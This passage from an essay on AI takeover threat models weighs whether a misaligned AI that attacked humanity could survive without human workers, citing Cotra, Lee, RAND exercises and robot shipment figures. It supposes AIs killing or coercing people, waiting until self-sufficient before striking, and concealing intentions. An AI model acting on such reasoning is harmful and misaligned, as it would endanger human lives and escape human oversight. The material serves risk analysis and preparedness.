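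Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction after a misaligned takeover at around 25%, and expects about half of all people to die on average. It says killing many people might make a takeover easier to complete or defend, but sparing them might keep human allies useful during a transition. It describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. One reader who followed the same reasoning gave no more than a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would care about people even a little. Neither estimate is based on data. Both concern what an AI would do after it had won, so they are not evidence that winning would be any easier.

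### The attacker's dependence on human industry

AI systems depend on people to make their chips, maintain their buildings and generate their electricity. A blow that breaks industry may therefore disable the attacking AI along with its victims. Human survivors can live for a time on stored food and then on farming, but a computer stops as soon as it loses power.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence to track when this dependence might end. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every person suddenly died. To avoid powering down, it would need robots to repair the grid and data centres. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. No AI can do this now. Cotra thinks AIs might become self-sufficient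 within five years, and more likely than not will within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that is much too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gave less than a 10% chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Six years after he wrote that delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, the company he had visited was much bigger, but its robots were still far from everywhere. Even with a working prototype of a robot that could match a person, he would expect production of the hundred million or more that might be needed to take 10 to 20 years.

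Lee's other main objection is tacit knowledge, which was also a problem for the makers of Fogbank. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems on this kind of work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories, where profits are large, than for the thousands of dull upstream jobs that keep them supplied. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs.

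Cotra and Lee agreed that today's AI population probably needs tens of millions of people, though Cotra called this a guess and said nobody had mapped which jobs are essential. They disagreed about how far the number could fall before robots took over entirely. Cotra suggested that a few thousand unskilled workers might be enough if they wore cameras and earpieces so that an AI could direct them. Lee thought it would take far more because the work is scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there when the machinery jams. Kokotajlo's position is closer to Cotra's. According to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo thinks a robot economy could start with today's best robots under a superintelligence's control, or with unskilled workers coached by phone.

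An AI that still needs people can't safely kill them, but it may be able to rule them, as Planned Obsolescence points out. The Spanish did this in Peru, where they ran mines with the labour of people they had defeated. So the AI's dependence on people is a much better argument against early extinction than against early loss of control. People would keep some power because the workers who run the electricity supply could shut it off, though many probably wouldn't if their families were threatened.

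### How small a nucleus of machines could regrow

If an attack wrecked industry, the AI would also have to regrow from whatever machines were left. In an online exchange in 2025, two commenters on AI safety argued about how few machines would be enough. One asked the other to imagine that everyone on earth had died, leaving a single AI that ran on one chip and was as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots would scavenge more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and build more robots from scavenged parts. Each new chip would run another copy of the AI. Solar cells can last 30 years, and some computer chips last for decades, so the machines would have a long time to work out how to make new cells and chips.

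The other commenter replied that power grids would fail within days and that the long supply chains robots depend on would break down too. They thought an AI that had not automated the economy beforehand would need at least several centuries before it could sustain robot production. Once it was clear that the solar panel in the example didn't need the grid, the commenter agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, although painfully and slowly.

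The first commenter also argued that an AI would not have to reproduce today's chip industry, which companies have optimized for cost. It could draw circuits with electron-beam machines, which are much slower than ASML's but far simpler to build, and make up for the low speed by using vast numbers of them. Degeneracy would help the attacker here, because a different, cruder technique could do the same job.

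The thought experiment shows that a blackout would not necessarily destroy an AI, but it relies on very favourable assumptions. The most important is that nobody is left alive, because a survivor with a hammer could end a recovery that depends on two robots. About one chip must also be enough to run a mind as capable as a brilliant person, whereas today's leading models run on many chips at once. Finally, the robots must be able to repair each other from scrap, and to build a third before they wear out, or the population would die out.

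### What robots could do in 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). More than 60% of them went into entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, together about 4,000 robots worldwide.

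TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a similar total of about 19,100, but puts the industrial and commercial share above 70%. The two figures may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out to dance at events.

Humanoid robots in factories are still slow. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, admits its Walker S2 reaches only 30% to 50% of a human worker's productivity. The company hopes for 80% by 2027. A person has to change the robot's hands when it switches tasks. In 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), the maker of a sewing-factory robot gave a lower figure, 20% to 30%, and the reporter watched the prototype take ten seconds to move a piece of cloth to a table. The same article reports that the carmaker BYD plans to put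 more than 20,000 humanoids into its own factories this year.

Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, calls humanoids fragile and dependent on highly structured surroundings (quoted in Chan 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*). A bombed substation would be highly unstructured. The problem lies in software as well as hardware, and Cotra thinks poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do. If she is right, a much more capable AI could get more out of existing robots.

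TechNode cites a projection that 60,000 robots will ship in 2026 and 500,000 a year by 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year. If that rate continued, the total built would reach about 10 million in 2034 and nearly 30 million in 2036. Those dates are close to Cotra's forecast, but the comparison assumes that no robot wears out and that each one replaces a worker. Lee worries especially about repairs. If factories made 500,000 robots a year and each lasted two years, the number in use would level off at about a million.

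Besides humanoids, Lee expects specialized machines to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs, with a person doing the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor. Such an economy could look almost fully automated and still stop within days if those people stayed at home.

### RAND's rehearsals of the first week

RAND has also studied the defenders' side. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in the spring of 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. Each two-hour run had two turns.

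In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital infrastructure around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four groups, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. Seven of the officials held or had held senior posts. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had only one among its twelve members.

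Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan, but against a rogue AI they wanted China's help in shutting down networks. They could not easily do both. Many thought existing capabilities were insufficient, and that an effective response to an AI that had spread so far might be nearly impossible. All four groups discussed backup systems for essential services and a way to reach China quickly. They also wanted advance plans for finding and shutting down infected machines. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telephone and internet connections, so the government would need a separate means of communication it could trust.

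Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and could not agree. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Role-play of this kind is good at revealing what officials don't know and which of their plans conflict, but it can't show how likely the crisis is or whether a real response would fail. RAND decided how far the AI had spread, so the participants' pessimism was partly a reaction to the scenario they were given. The exercise also ended in the second week, with the participants still alive, in one room and able to talk. It therefore tested how an intact leadership might respond to a shock, but not regrowth after that leadership is lost. RAND's Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants already have some of the capabilities they asked for. Comparing those runs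 with the first four could show which capabilities change people's decisions.

Better preparation might stop the crisis from reaching that stage. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study from three months earlier, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommend shared warning signs, regular drills at AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and better tracking of computing power. These measures would make it harder for an AI to acquire the headquarters that Karnofsky describes.

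*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that infrastructure defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against a rogue state or company that had an obedient one. It is far from certain that such defences can be built, and the paper itself describes hardening as difficult.

More drastic options would use the attacker's own method and strike the AI everywhere at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, makes a preliminary study of three: a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a wide area; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialized AI tools built to fight the rogue one. The first two would disrupt systems that people depend on as well as the AI. People can survive without electronics and an AI can't, but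 a long blackout would kill a great many people and cut the survivors off from one another just when they needed to organize. The pulse would also have to reach every site where the AI had copies, so the defender would face the same difficulty as an attacker trying to strike everything at once.

### The attacker's clock and the defenders' clock

If an AI struck before it could manage without people, it would have to become self-sufficient before they reorganized well enough to stop it. In the historical cases, people filled leading posts within days or weeks, and within months or a few years they built organizations able to resist. By Lee's figures, the AI would depend on people for at least a decade even after a good robot existed. By Cotra's, it would depend on them for up to ten years from now. On either view, people attacked in 2026 would probably have time to organize before the AI could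 do without them.

Survivors who had time to organize could still fail, as the Polish underground did. The AI could also avoid the race by waiting until it was self-sufficient, as the AI in *AI 2027* does. Its dependence on people protects them only if it attacks before then, or if someone discovers its intentions while it waits.

The balance changes with the number of people the AI still needs. The last two columns of the table are untested inferences.

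| People the AI needs | If the attack stopped industry | What survivors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions, Cotra's guess for today | Most AI systems would stop within days | Strike, sabotage equipment or cut the power |
| A few thousand | The AI could continue at a few protected sites | Find those sites, or win over the workers |
| None | The AI could repair the damage | Hide, or attack its machines directly |

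The most important unknown for the near future is probably how workers would behave. If power-station staff fled or refused to work, the AI would run out of backup power and most of its copies would stop, possibly before people had chosen new leaders. If the staff kept working, out of fear, for pay or because they didn't know whom they were working for, the AI could build more robots each month and would need fewer workers. Most staff would quite possibly keep working at first, because hospitals and water pumps need the same electricity, and turning it off would hurt their neighbours as well as the attacker.

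Nobody knows how many workers the AI would have to keep, or how much computing power a capable system will need in a few years. It is also unclear whether separate AI systems would cooperate for long, or how well an AI could repair unfamiliar machinery by trial and error. Researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty before a crisis. Cotra proposes mapping every job that keeps AI systems running and tracking how many still need a person. A steady fall in that number would be a warning that people were losing one of their main protections, even if every AI system was behaving well.
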